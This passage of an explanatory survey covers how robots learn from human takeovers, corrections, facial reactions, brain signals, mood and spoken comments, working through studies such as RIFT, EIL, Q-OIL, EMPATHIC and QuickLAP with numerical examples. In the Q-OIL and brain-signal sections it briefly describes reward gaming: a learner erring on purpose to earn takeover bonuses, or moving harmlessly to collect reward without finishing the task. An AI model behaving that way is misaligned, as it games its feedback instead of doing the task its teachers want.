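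Suppose the prior policy carries a mug to the cupboard carefully 60 per cent of the time, rushes it there 30 per cent of the time and leaves it in the sink 10 per cent of the time. The teacher stops the robot whenever it rushes. For this single decision, RIFT removes rushing and keeps the other two options in their old proportions, so the robot carries the mug carefully about 86 per cent of the time and leaves it in the sink about 14 per cent of the time. RLIF in effect uses a prior policy with no preferences, so it would choose each of the remaining two options 50 per cent of the time.

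In the lander tests, Pronovost and colleagues also made the supervisor less reliable. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the craft at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| Stops it 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
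| Makes a needless stop in about 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| Makes a needless stop in about 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops did RIFT little harm because they reduce the average penalty without moving it to other actions. A needless stop does more damage because it ends the run, so the program gets no data on what would have happened next.

RIFT was equally good at finding new ways to land when the supervisor was so strict that it would have stopped even the expert program. It approached more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. But when the supervisor's rule concerned only horizontal movement, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground, because the stops gave them no information about avoiding crashes.

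The results depend heavily on the prior policy. As a check, the researchers trained a prior policy only to avoid stops. It landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed this, because the prior policy added no information to what the stops already provided. They also prove that no rule for choosing between policies on the same face is best for every possible task. A household robot trained in other people's kitchens would therefore keep those people's habits wherever its own teacher didn't step in. The study used only simulated supervisors, so it doesn't show when real people would have stopped the lander.

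### When do people step in?

EIL assumes that a person steps in whenever, and only when, the robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested this with 60 people, who each watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. They could take hold of the arm at any time. The researchers told them the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. Without correction, a competent version of the robot would have got 75 per cent of its placements right, and an incompetent version 25 per cent.

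People failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the incompetent robot's mistakes, but only 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's good placements, compared with 2.0 per cent of the incompetent robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite in both cases, because they thought people would trust the competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt.

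The difference affects how much a robot should infer from a correction or the lack of one. Suppose a placement is equally likely to be right or wrong. Given these rates, if nobody corrects it, the chance that it was wrong is 10 per cent with the incompetent robot and 3 per cent with the competent one. If somebody does correct it, the chance is 98 per cent with the incompetent robot and 91 per cent with the competent one. So when people were watching the competent robot, their inaction was better evidence of success, but their corrections were slightly weaker evidence of a mistake.

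People also corrected the competent robot earlier. When it took the shortest route, it had an average of 14.2 per cent of its path left when they corrected it, compared with 4.6 per cent for the incompetent robot. How much people tolerate therefore depends on the robot's record, much as praise for the virtual dogs depended on how they had behaved before. A fixed boundary like EIL's would be too lenient for one robot or too strict for the other.

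The study also compared the shortest route with legible motion, which exaggerates the robot's path so that an observer can tell early where it is heading. Legible motion had no clear effect on how accurately people judged when to step in, but with only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

People may respond to a lack of progress more than to a single bad action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They separately trained a program to do each task well and used it to estimate the value of every situation and action. By this measure, the robot's actions just before a person took over were about as good as its actions at other times, but over the preceding stretch of behaviour, the value of its situation had stopped rising or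 begun to fall.

This fits an earlier observation in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a difficult part of the task, and hand back control once it is through. However, participants in the 2026 study were told to step in if the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so the instructions may have produced some of the pattern.

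Teegavarapu and colleagues used the finding to build a simulated supervisor that is likely to step in when progress over recent steps falls below a threshold. On data from real people, it predicted 61 per cent of the moments when they intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on how bad the latest action was. Only 17.5 per cent of its predicted interventions matched real ones, compared with 11 per cent for the other rule. Lack of progress is therefore a useful but imprecise clue to when people will intervene.

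The timing of a correction can also help a robot guess what a person wants before they finish moving its arm. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same kind of shape-placing task. They trained a model to predict when someone would step in, given the robot's path and the hole where the shape belonged. They then used the model to infer which hole would best explain a correction at that moment.

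Suppose the kitchen robot is moving a mug towards the shelf. It estimates that a teacher who wants the mug in the cupboard would step in at this moment with a probability of 0.30, and that one who wants it on the shelf would do so with a probability of 0.05. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and the teacher steps in, the probability that the teacher wants the mug in the cupboard rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent, before the robot has considered which way the teacher is pulling.

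Wang and colleagues combined this timing information with where people took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections made before the last tenth of the robot's path, the combination identified the goal more accurately than either kind of information alone. When the researchers included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse. On this simple task, timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole. It could still help a robot start cooperating sooner.

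### When the takeover comes late

A person may notice a mistake but not act immediately, and a late takeover teaches the robot less. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a robot drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before a collision, the robot is shown how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the path.

The researchers used a simulated humanoid and a simulated supervisor to measure how much such delays hurt learning. The robot learned only by copying what the supervisor did. With equally large sets of takeovers, it averaged 4,165 points after training on those with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

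Delayed interventions are a particular problem for EIL because it treats inaction as approval. In Zhu and colleagues' motorway test, every drive with EIL ended in a collision or another serious error, an even worse result than copying the expert. They attribute this to EIL's assumption that the expert would intervene promptly if anything were wrong. On the roundabout, though, EIL failed in 30 per cent of drives, slightly less often than copying, so learning from inaction can still help despite some delay.

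RIFT succeeded with delays of up to 64 steps, but its simulated supervisor always reacted after the same number of steps (or at the end of the run, if that came first), whereas a person's delay varies. RIFT also had a prior policy that kept it trying to land even when the stops were misleading. Asking people how late they stepped in, as Zhu and colleagues did, may therefore still be necessary.

It isn't clear whether people react more slowly as a robot improves. Zhu and colleagues assumed that growing trust makes supervisors less attentive, and asked their experts to take over later as the car got better. But in the shape-placing study, people corrected a competent robot sooner. They watched it for about an hour and had nothing else to do. Someone who has lived with a reliable robot for a year may well pay less attention, but neither experiment lasted long enough to show this.

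People can intervene sooner if they can see a mistake coming. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that shows the person where the robot is predicted to go if it continues with its current action. If the person steps in, the program records that they prefer their own action to the robot's in the current situation and in each of the next L predicted situations. The robot can therefore learn about dangerous situations without entering them.

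Choosing L involves a compromise. If a driver steers left to avoid a parked car, steering left a moment later is probably still better than going straight, but much further along the predicted path it could take the car off the road. A small L leaves out some dangerous situations, while a large one applies the correction where it no longer makes sense. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the robot's performance can fall below the person's. This limit depends on both kinds of error, so the best L balances them.

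### How good are the corrections?

The update rule for pushes and EIL's third requirement both assume that the person's action is better than the robot's. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections improved on what the robot was about to do.

The researchers also estimated how long it would take to finish the task after each action. After a typical correction, finishing would take about 3.2 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations, in which people did the whole task themselves. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot was further from finishing at the end than at the beginning. The participants had controlled robots remotely before, so beginners might do worse. But the estimates came from a program that had learned its own way of doing each task. If a person preferred to pick up an object from the other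 side, some of their corrections may have looked worse than they were.

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions the person took during a takeover, on top of the reward for completing the task. It also weakly encourages the robot to copy these actions. As the person steps in less often, the bonus has less influence relative to the task reward.

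The bonus could give the robot a reason to make mistakes so that a person will take over. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the mistake that led to the takeover would gain 0.09 in value, and the action before it would gain 0.081. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current action but uses the first estimate for everything that follows, so the person's action gets the full 0.1 and the mistake before it gets none of the bonus.

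Four people then supervised Q-OIL and five alternatives on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL succeeded most often, and people had to intervene less than with the other main methods. The researchers also tested it on a two-armed robot against a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for the other method. With Q-OIL, the person was in control for 18 per cent of training on the backpack task and 11 per cent on the pouring task, compared with 25 and 24 per cent with the other method.

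Q-OIL can learn from poor corrections because it has a separate way to detect when the robot has succeeded. In one test, an image classifier detected whether a pen was in a bowl. A robot that is still learning whether its teacher wants the mug in the cupboard or on the shelf has no such detector, so a clumsy correction may be its best evidence of what the teacher wants.

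## Can a robot read a startled face or a change of mood?

Suppose a robot is learning to throw a basketball through a hoop, and its teacher scores each throw with a button. One throw misses and goes through a window. The teacher looks surprised and angry, and gives the lowest score. Cederborg and Oudeyer use this example to show how a face can help with credit assignment. From the score alone, the robot might conclude that the ball landed much too far from the hoop. The teacher's expression suggests that something broke, in which case the robot should mainly learn to keep the ball away from the window.

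Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the score is about the distance and 50 per cent that it is about the window. If its teacher looks shocked eight times in ten when something breaks, but once in twenty when a throw goes wide, a shocked face raises the probability that the score is about the window to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 94 per cent.

To learn the right lesson, the robot has to detect the reaction, find its cause and decide what it implies for future behaviour. It can succeed at detection and still get the rest wrong. Kate Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale University, gave an example in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). A woman playing a video game with a computer-controlled partner looked confused and upset after an alien hit her own spaceship and she lost her first life. Her expression could easily pass for criticism of the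 partner, so a program that recognised it perfectly and counted it as −1 would have penalised the partner for something it didn't do.

Even when the robot knows what caused a reaction, the reaction's meaning can be unclear. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A teacher who smiles when the robot drops a plastic mug may be amused, but probably doesn't want the robot to do it again.

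Detecting emotions more accurately doesn't always help a robot learn what its teacher wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine two programs that read body language equally accurately, but one misses anger and boredom while the other misses disappointment and fear. Which program is more useful depends on which emotions the teacher shows when the robot does something wrong.

### From faces to rewards

Cui and colleagues' EMPATHIC method learns to predict a task statistic, such as a reward or an advantage, from a person's reactions, without trying to name emotions. In the first stage, people watch a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a program learns which reactions go with which rewards. In the second stage, a robot does a task whose rewards it hasn't been given, and the program estimates them from an observer's face.

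Seventeen people watched a simulated bus drive around a grid. The reward function gave the bus 6 points for picking up a passenger and deducted 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the bus's score, so they had a reason to want it to do well. They knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to teach or to be expressive. The researchers had deliberately made the bus's routes imperfect.

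The six researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched the recordings next to a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is the average for guessing and −1 is a reversed ranking. Only one researcher, who averaged 0.57, did clearly better than chance. The faces contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers had trouble using it.

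The program first measures head movements and small facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow or a lowered corner of the mouth. A neural network then processes the measurements from shortly before each event, because people may see a crash coming, and shortly after it, to allow for delayed reactions. The network gives a probability to each of the three rewards.

Suppose the bus hits object A, and the network uses the observer's face to assign a probability of 60 per cent to −5, 30 per cent to −1 and 10 per cent to +6. The bus then hits object B, and the network gives these rewards 10, 20 and 70 per cent. There are six ways to match the three rewards to the three kinds of object. The program scores each match by multiplying the probabilities of the rewards it assigns to A and B, so "A is the parked car and B is the passenger" gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The six scores add up to 0.81, so the probability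 of this match is 0.42 / 0.81, or about 52 per cent, up from 17 per cent before the two reactions. Later reactions can correct an early mistake, so the network doesn't have to read every face correctly.

The program ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings of the same 17 people that it had not trained on. Cui and colleagues then tested it live with ten new people. The bus updated its estimates of the rewards as it drove and acted on the most likely set. It scored higher than a randomly moving bus with nine of the ten observers, and with seven, the rewards it rated most likely at the end of the session would lead to the best behaviour. Random movement is a low standard, and each person took part in only one session.

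The network doesn't require information about the task a person is watching, so the researchers could also test it on a different one. Fourteen of the original observers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only aluminium cans into a recycling bin. The program rated how positive their faces were and averaged the ratings for each of eight recorded movements. The resulting order matched the true one fairly well, scoring 0.70 on the same scale. But averaging over several people removes some of the noise in their reactions, and a household robot may have only one person to observe.

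The experiment's design had already removed most of the difficulty of working out what caused a reaction. Observers sat in an isolated room with little to react to except the bus, and the program only had to consider three kinds of event. Their pay also made it fairly clear what a reaction implied, because they lost money when an event lost points. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people usually have tasks of their own, and that EMPATHIC doesn't model changing expectations. Someone who has seen the bus pick up ten passengers may barely react to the eleventh, although it is still worth 6 points.

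### Reactions in context

Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, studied people who were busy with their own part of a task. In an online experiment, 194 people played two games of Space Invaders, shooting at descending aliens alongside a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner crossed to the player's side twice to help while aliens remained on its own side. In the other, it helped only after clearing its own side. Candon recorded the players' faces and trained programs to predict which partner each person would say they preferred. Sixty per cent preferred late help, 26 per cent early help, and 14 per cent had no preference.

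The table shows F1 scores for the most successful type of program. An F1 score accounts for both the cases a program misses and its false predictions. The three possible answers have equal weight in these scores, so a program that always predicts "late help" scores only 0.25.

| Information used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None (random guesses in proportion to the true answers) | 0.33 |
| Survey answers about each game | 0.50 |
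| Survey answers and reactions | 0.56 |
| Survey answers, reactions and events in the game | 0.60 |

Reactions helped, and so did information about events in the game. Candon didn't test survey answers and events without reactions, so it's unclear whether events helped the program interpret the reactions or predicted people's preferences by themselves. Each score is also the best of several versions, and there were more versions to choose from when the program had more kinds of information, which may explain part of the improvement. One of the four types of program did worse when it used reactions as well as survey answers.

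The survey answers, which included whether people had liked the partner's behaviour, contributed most to the predictions. A household robot won't normally have a completed questionnaire, but it can often use what it detects around it to rule out some causes of a reaction. If it sees its teacher touch a hot kettle and grimace, it shouldn't treat the grimace as criticism of where it put the mug.

In the interview with AIhub, Candon said that learning from reactions alone was so hard that she now combines them with explicit feedback. She also suggested that a reaction might be a good moment for the robot to ask for feedback. The person could then explain what the robot can't work out.

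An earlier experiment in Candon's dissertation shows that the timing of such requests matters. Seventy-one people played Space Invaders beside a small humanoid robot called Nao, which reminded them to rate its play with two keys. When the reminder came just before the robot tried a new behaviour, people gave 22 ratings a minute over the next ten seconds, compared with 12 when it came just after. They also responded less in the second game with a reminder than in the first, so a robot that asks after every change of expression may soon get few answers. The experiment did not test reminders prompted by people's expressions.

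### Noticing a mistake without showing it

A robot can't detect a reaction that the person doesn't show. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 240 conversations between 40 people and Furhat, a robot head that explained cooking recipes and asked questions. The robot followed a script with four kinds of mistake: interrupting, giving too much information, giving too little and making irrelevant comments. After replying to each thing the robot said, people used a button to report whether it had made a mistake, so the researchers didn't have to assume that people had noticed every scripted one. People reported a mistake in 27.2 per cent of about 2,600 exchanges.

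The researchers trained several programs to use video of the person's face to identify exchanges with a reported mistake. None did better than chance on people it had not seen before. Given one exchange with a reported mistake and one without, the best program would rank them correctly 48 per cent of the time.

A program of the same design could recognise obvious confusion. On short clips of people who looked either clearly confused or neutral, the equivalent figure was 78 per cent, although the test used only about 28 clips. Part of the problem in the conversations may have been that the step for detecting facial movement found only 61 per cent of the moments that the researchers had marked by hand in a sample.

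But people who saw the whole exchanges also did badly. Seventeen raters watched the same 20 exchanges without sound, and six of the exchanges contained a reported mistake. On average, raters saw a mistake in 50 per cent of the exchanges that had one and in 41 per cent of those that had none. So when a rater saw a mistake, the probability that there was one rose only from 30 to about 34 per cent. The raters agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict.

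Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. Six exchanges are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. The researchers also removed the sound so that the raters would have the same information as the programs and wouldn't judge the robot's words for themselves, but this may have hidden reactions in people's words or tone of voice.

### Reactions to a coffee robot

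Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. Forty-nine people used it in 39 visits, alone or in groups of up to seven. The robot made 43 errors, some programmed by the researchers, such as forgetting the cup, and others unintended. People reacted visibly or audibly to 42 of them.

Many of these reactions also occurred when nothing was wrong. The table compares the share of errors that drew each reaction with the share of visits in which it occurred at other times.

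| Reaction | Errors | Visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because a visit lasted more than five minutes on average and gave people more time to smile than a single error did. They still show why errors are hard to detect, since smiles were common both during errors and at other times. Grimaces appeared only during errors, but a robot that relied on grimaces would have missed about four errors in five.

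People also reacted to their companions, their phones and people walking past. In 44 per cent of visits, they filmed the robot when no error was occurring, and Stiber and colleagues attribute this and some of the smiling to novelty. Some users mistook intended behaviour for an error, such as the robot's tight grip on a cup or its use of two cups to protect people from the heat. The robot could learn from such reactions, but it would be wrong to conclude that it had failed to carry out its plan.

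A surprised reaction could even follow a success. Of the seven people who came back to the robot on other occasions, three leaned in, smiled or gave a thumbs up when it got through a step that had gone wrong before. People had also reacted during the earlier error, so a robot that detected only that someone had reacted at this step could easily register the success as another failure.

The delay between an error and a reaction also made the cause harder to find. On average, people first reacted 18.8 seconds after the error became visible, though this varied a lot. Some of the delay models described earlier use only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Some errors also drew several reactions as their effects became clear. For example, after the robot dropped a coffee capsule, it went on to close the machine and brew hot water. A robot that linked each reaction to its latest movement could learn that closing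 the machine was wrong, when it should have picked up the capsule.

### Why the two studies differ

Stiber and colleagues knew when each error had happened and looked for a reaction to it, whereas the raters in the study by Janssens and colleagues had to judge from a person's behaviour whether there had been a mistake. If people smile at nearly every error but also smile most of the time anyway, the first method will find a reaction to almost every error, but raters using the second will learn very little from a smile.

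The situations differed too. When a robot arm forgets a cup, the mistake is visible and the customer may not get the coffee they ordered. An irrelevant remark about a recipe is easier to overlook, and it had no consequences for the people in the laboratory. The coffee study also counted speech, physical help and walking away as reactions, whereas the raters saw only silent video of someone talking to a robot. Being with others also seems to have made people more likely to react. Everyone in a group reacted to the coffee robot's errors, but people on their own didn't always.

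Janssens and colleagues suggest that the feedback button may have made people less expressive. Someone who can report a mistake by pressing a button has less need to frown at the robot. The robot also never responded to people's expressions, which gave them little reason to keep making them. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. On this evidence, a kitchen robot is more likely to learn from its teacher's reaction that it has dropped a mug than that it has talked for too long.

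### Brain signals

Electrical activity in the brain might reveal a reaction that a person's face does not. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a decoder program estimated the probability that a two-second recording of brain activity contained an error-related potential, the brain's involuntary response to a perceived mistake. It was 70 to 90 per cent accurate for most of the 12 people in the dataset, but only slightly better than chance for some.

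Even 80 per cent accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in one of every 20 movements, and the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not there was a mistake. In 1,000 movements, the decoder will flag 40 of the 50 mistakes, but also 190 of the 950 good movements. Only about 17 per cent of its alarms will be real. A robot could still learn by combining many of these signals, but it shouldn't stop what it is doing after each one.

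The study used the decoder's estimates to train a simulated arm to carry a can past obstacles. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 54 per cent when it used a detailed reward function designed by hand. It never succeeded when it received only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings from the same dataset to study how much influence the brain signal should have. They calculated the reward at each step as

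total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

Here p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person perceived an error, and α is the weight given to the brain signal. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the signal lowers the reward by 0.09. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of tests without the brain signal, 37 per cent with α at 0.3 and 14 per cent with α at 0.5. In the earlier study, the largest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. Results varied widely between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

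Kim and colleagues suggest that a large weight amplifies errors in the decoder and makes the arm too cautious. The formula may also contribute, because it rewards the arm at every step that seems unlikely to be an error. With a large weight, the arm could collect reward by moving harmlessly without finishing the task, much as the virtual dogs collected praise without going to the house. Either way, a designer has to find a suitable weight by trial and error, which is difficult if the robot has no other way to tell whether it has succeeded.

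During the simulation, the program replayed brain activity recorded years earlier, when the 12 people had watched a different robot. Nobody watched the arm in these experiments. The researchers say little in either paper about how they chose which recording to play after a particular movement. The choice matters because the signals can guide the arm only if recordings of perceived errors follow movements that a person would consider errors.

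The experiments therefore suggest that a learner can use a noisy decoder, but they don't show that the arm learned what anyone wanted. According to the earlier study, people like robots to keep a comfortable distance from obstacles, even if this means taking a longer route, but old recordings can't show whether anyone would have felt comfortable with this arm. Even an accurate decoder wouldn't identify the cause of a reaction by itself. If a teacher notices a mistake while watching the robot and listening to the radio, the robot still has to work out whether the mistake was its own or came from the radio.

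### A bad moment or a bad mood

A startled look lasts a few seconds and usually has a recent cause, while a mood can last all morning and change how the robot should interpret everything the teacher does in that time. In a theory they didn't test, Cederborg and Oudeyer proposed that a model of a teacher could treat the teacher's attitude, such as anger or happiness, as one of the things that determine when they press a feedback button. They also suggested that a teacher irritated by a failed attempt might be more likely to demonstrate the task again.

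Suppose a teacher in a good mood says "no" to 50 per cent of badly placed mugs and 5 per cent of well-placed ones. In a bad mood, the teacher says "no" to 90 per cent of badly placed mugs and 40 per cent of well-placed ones. If good and bad placements are equally likely beforehand, the chances that a placement was bad are as follows.

| Teacher's mood | After "no" | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 91% | 34% |
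| Bad | 69% | 14% |

When the teacher is in a bad mood, their criticism is weaker evidence of a mistake, but their silence is stronger evidence of success. A robot that ignored mood would overreact to the criticism. It could also treat ten complaints from a teacher irritated by a phone call as independent evidence about mugs, even though the same mood influenced all ten.

The robot could separate a reaction from a mood by comparing the teacher's current expression with their expressions over the past hour. EMPATHIC already does something similar with head position, subtracting a running average to detect nods and shakes. The same method could distinguish a frown that appeared when the robot put down the mug from one that was there before the robot came in. The earlier frown would still be useful as evidence of mood.

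Known good actions provide another clue. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the teacher in the table is in a bad mood. It puts a mug where it is certain the teacher wants it, and hears "no". A bad mood would produce this reaction with a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.05 for a good one, so the chance of a bad mood rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or about 67 per cent. (Learning what one teacher's expressions mean is a separate problem, which requires more than a single morning.)

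Some evidence suggests that people's reactions depend on what happened earlier. In each of 13 visits, the coffee robot made more than one error. In seven of these visits, people's comments became more negative, and some people jeered at the robot or predicted its next failure. In six, people lost interest, for example by looking at a phone or walking away. People stepped in to help in nine of the 13, so repeated errors didn't always drive them away. With so few visits, these figures can't show whether people were in a worse mood, trusted the robot less or had seen enough.

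People may also react less as they get used to a robot. Candon found signs of this in recordings of 72 people playing Space Invaders with Nao and 40 people doing a photography task with another robot. A blank face late in a session may therefore be weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong than one at the start. Many programs look at only a few seconds at a time, and Candon argues that they should take more of the interaction's history into account.

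Neither EMPATHIC nor the brain-signal studies estimate a person's mood and use it to reinterpret later feedback. Candon's preference programs come somewhat closer, because they average people's expressions over much longer periods. But they use these averages to predict which partner a person preferred, not to reinterpret a later "no" from someone who has been frowning.

A robot that models its teacher's mood must take care not to use that mood to dismiss criticism it deserves. If the robot has dropped three mugs and its teacher is now angry, the anger is evidence about its behaviour, even if the teacher's latest "no" came after it put a mug in the right place. The robot should then become less confident in how it handles mugs, but needn't change where it puts them. If the teacher came home angry, before the robot had done anything, the anger is much weaker evidence that the robot did something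 wrong.

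## Do spoken comments make the meaning clear?

A teacher who frowns at a mug on the shelf could instead say "mugs go in the cupboard", and the robot would not have to guess what was wrong. But many comments are vaguer, and a spoken "good" gives the robot hardly more information than a press of the plus button.

### Praise, instructions and descriptions

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* distinguishes three kinds of comment by what they refer to. Suppose the robot has just put a red mug on the shelf.

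| Comment | Kind | What it refers to | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Evaluative | What the robot just did | Whether the teacher liked the place, the choice of mug or the careful grip |
| "Put it in the cupboard" | Imperative | One particular action | Whether other mugs should go there too |
| "Red mugs belong in the cupboard" | Descriptive | A feature of the goal | How much this matters if the cupboard is nearly full |

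For all three kinds of comment, the study's program scores how positive the comment is, identifies the features it refers to, such as a colour or a shape, and adjusts the values of those features to explain the score.

When a teacher gives general praise, the robot has to work out which features earned it, a credit assignment problem that naming the feature solves. Suppose a robot collects three pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher writes "keep it up excellent", which the program scores as +17. With the study's settings, a learner with no earlier evidence would assign pink squares a value of about +20 and yellow circles about +7, even if the teacher dislikes yellow circles. If the teacher had praised the pink squares by name and the comment had the same score, the learner would assign them about +17 and leave yellow circles at 0.

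*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to feedback in which people choose the better of two attempts. The choice alone doesn't show which of several features mattered, so the method also uses the person's reasons.

### How people taught with words

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* studied which kinds of comment people use by putting 208 online workers into pairs. In each of ten rounds, one person had eight seconds to steer a simulated robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, which were worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other person, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth. After each round, the teacher could type whatever they liked.

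This produced 1,040 messages, counting everything a teacher typed after a round as one. Of these, 63 per cent contained evaluative comments, 34 per cent descriptive ones and 6 per cent imperative ones, with some containing more than one kind. Teachers relied more on descriptions at first and moved towards plain praise as the learners improved, but this trend reversed when learners did badly in the sixth round. So people gave the most specific comments when the learner needed them most, but a robot that is already fairly good will mostly hear "great job". Imperative comments were probably rare because it was easier to name a valuable colour than to describe the best route. They may be more common in a kitchen, where a teacher can point and say "in there".

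The researchers then built three learners. The literal learner scored each comment using a list of positive and negative words, and used simple rules to find the colours, shapes or corners of the screen the comment mentioned. The pragmatic learner added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a neutral comment such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered the value of every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned. The third learner was a neural network trained on earlier pairs to predict each shape's value directly from the teacher's words and the robot's behaviour.

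Another 148 people each taught one of these learners. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the highest possible score. The researchers also tested the programs on messages from the original pairs.

| Learner | Earlier messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner scored nearly as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. Its assumptions helped most with descriptive comments. When the researchers trained the programs only on these comments from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal learner scored 40.6. With live teachers, the neural network did about as well as the literal learner, but it misread comments describing what to avoid, which were rare in its training data.

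### Learning from what the teacher left out

Lowering the value of everything the teacher doesn't mention is a crude form of pragmatic reasoning, in which a listener considers what else the speaker could have said. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who says they ate some of the cookies. A listener concludes that they didn't eat them all, because otherwise "all" would have been more precise.

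Suppose the robot has put away four mugs and starts with a 25 per cent probability for each possible number of correctly placed mugs, from one to four. The teacher says "some of those are right", which is literally true in all four cases. But if all four mugs were right, the teacher could also have said "all". That would make a literal listener certain of the answer, while "some" would leave the listener only 25 per cent sure of it. If the teacher chooses each word in proportion to how sure it would make such a listener of the right answer, they would say "some" in this case with a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20 per cent. If fewer than four were right, "some" would be the only true option, so the teacher would always say it. After hearing "some", the robot should therefore lower the probability that all four are right from 25 per cent to 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 6 per cent.

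Whether a person gives an instruction or a description can also suggest how widely the comment applies. In an experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 99 people advised imaginary tourists on which mushrooms to pick. They mostly gave instructions when a tourist would visit only one patch, and mostly gave descriptions when the tourist would go on to patches the adviser couldn't see. Similarly, "put it in the cupboard" may apply only to this mug, while "mugs belong in the cupboard" probably also applies tomorrow.

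The researchers tested a listener that estimated both what the mushrooms were worth and how far ahead each person was thinking. Its expected reward in new patches averaged 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took every comment literally. Two listeners that used a fixed estimate of how far ahead people were thinking scored 0.83 and 0.91.

People also reveal preferences through the details they choose to mention. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The customer probably cares about the airline, and may still prefer cheap flights when the airline is the same. A program that inferred preferences from such wording was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than programs that used comments only to pick out a flight. But even customers who tried to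 list all their preferences left trade-offs unclear, such as how much more they would pay for a favourite airline.

No fixed rule will cover everything people leave unsaid. In a test question from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance was, and she replies "Alex sang a song." The expected interpretation is that the performance was dull, but the pragmatic learner described earlier would count a neutral comment like this as praise.

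### Turning comments into rewards

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can interpret comments without a hand-written list of words. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used one, GPT-4o, to interpret what people said while they physically corrected a simulated car or robot arm. GPT-4o receives the comment, the change the correction made to each feature (such as distance from traffic cones or position in the lane), and each feature's current weight. It outputs which features the comment concerns, how much their weights should change, and a confidence level.

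The robot then combines the comment with the push. For a feature that the comment concerns, with the settings the researchers use to illustrate the method, the rule is

change in weight = (σ² × change from the push + change from the comment) / (σ² + 1)

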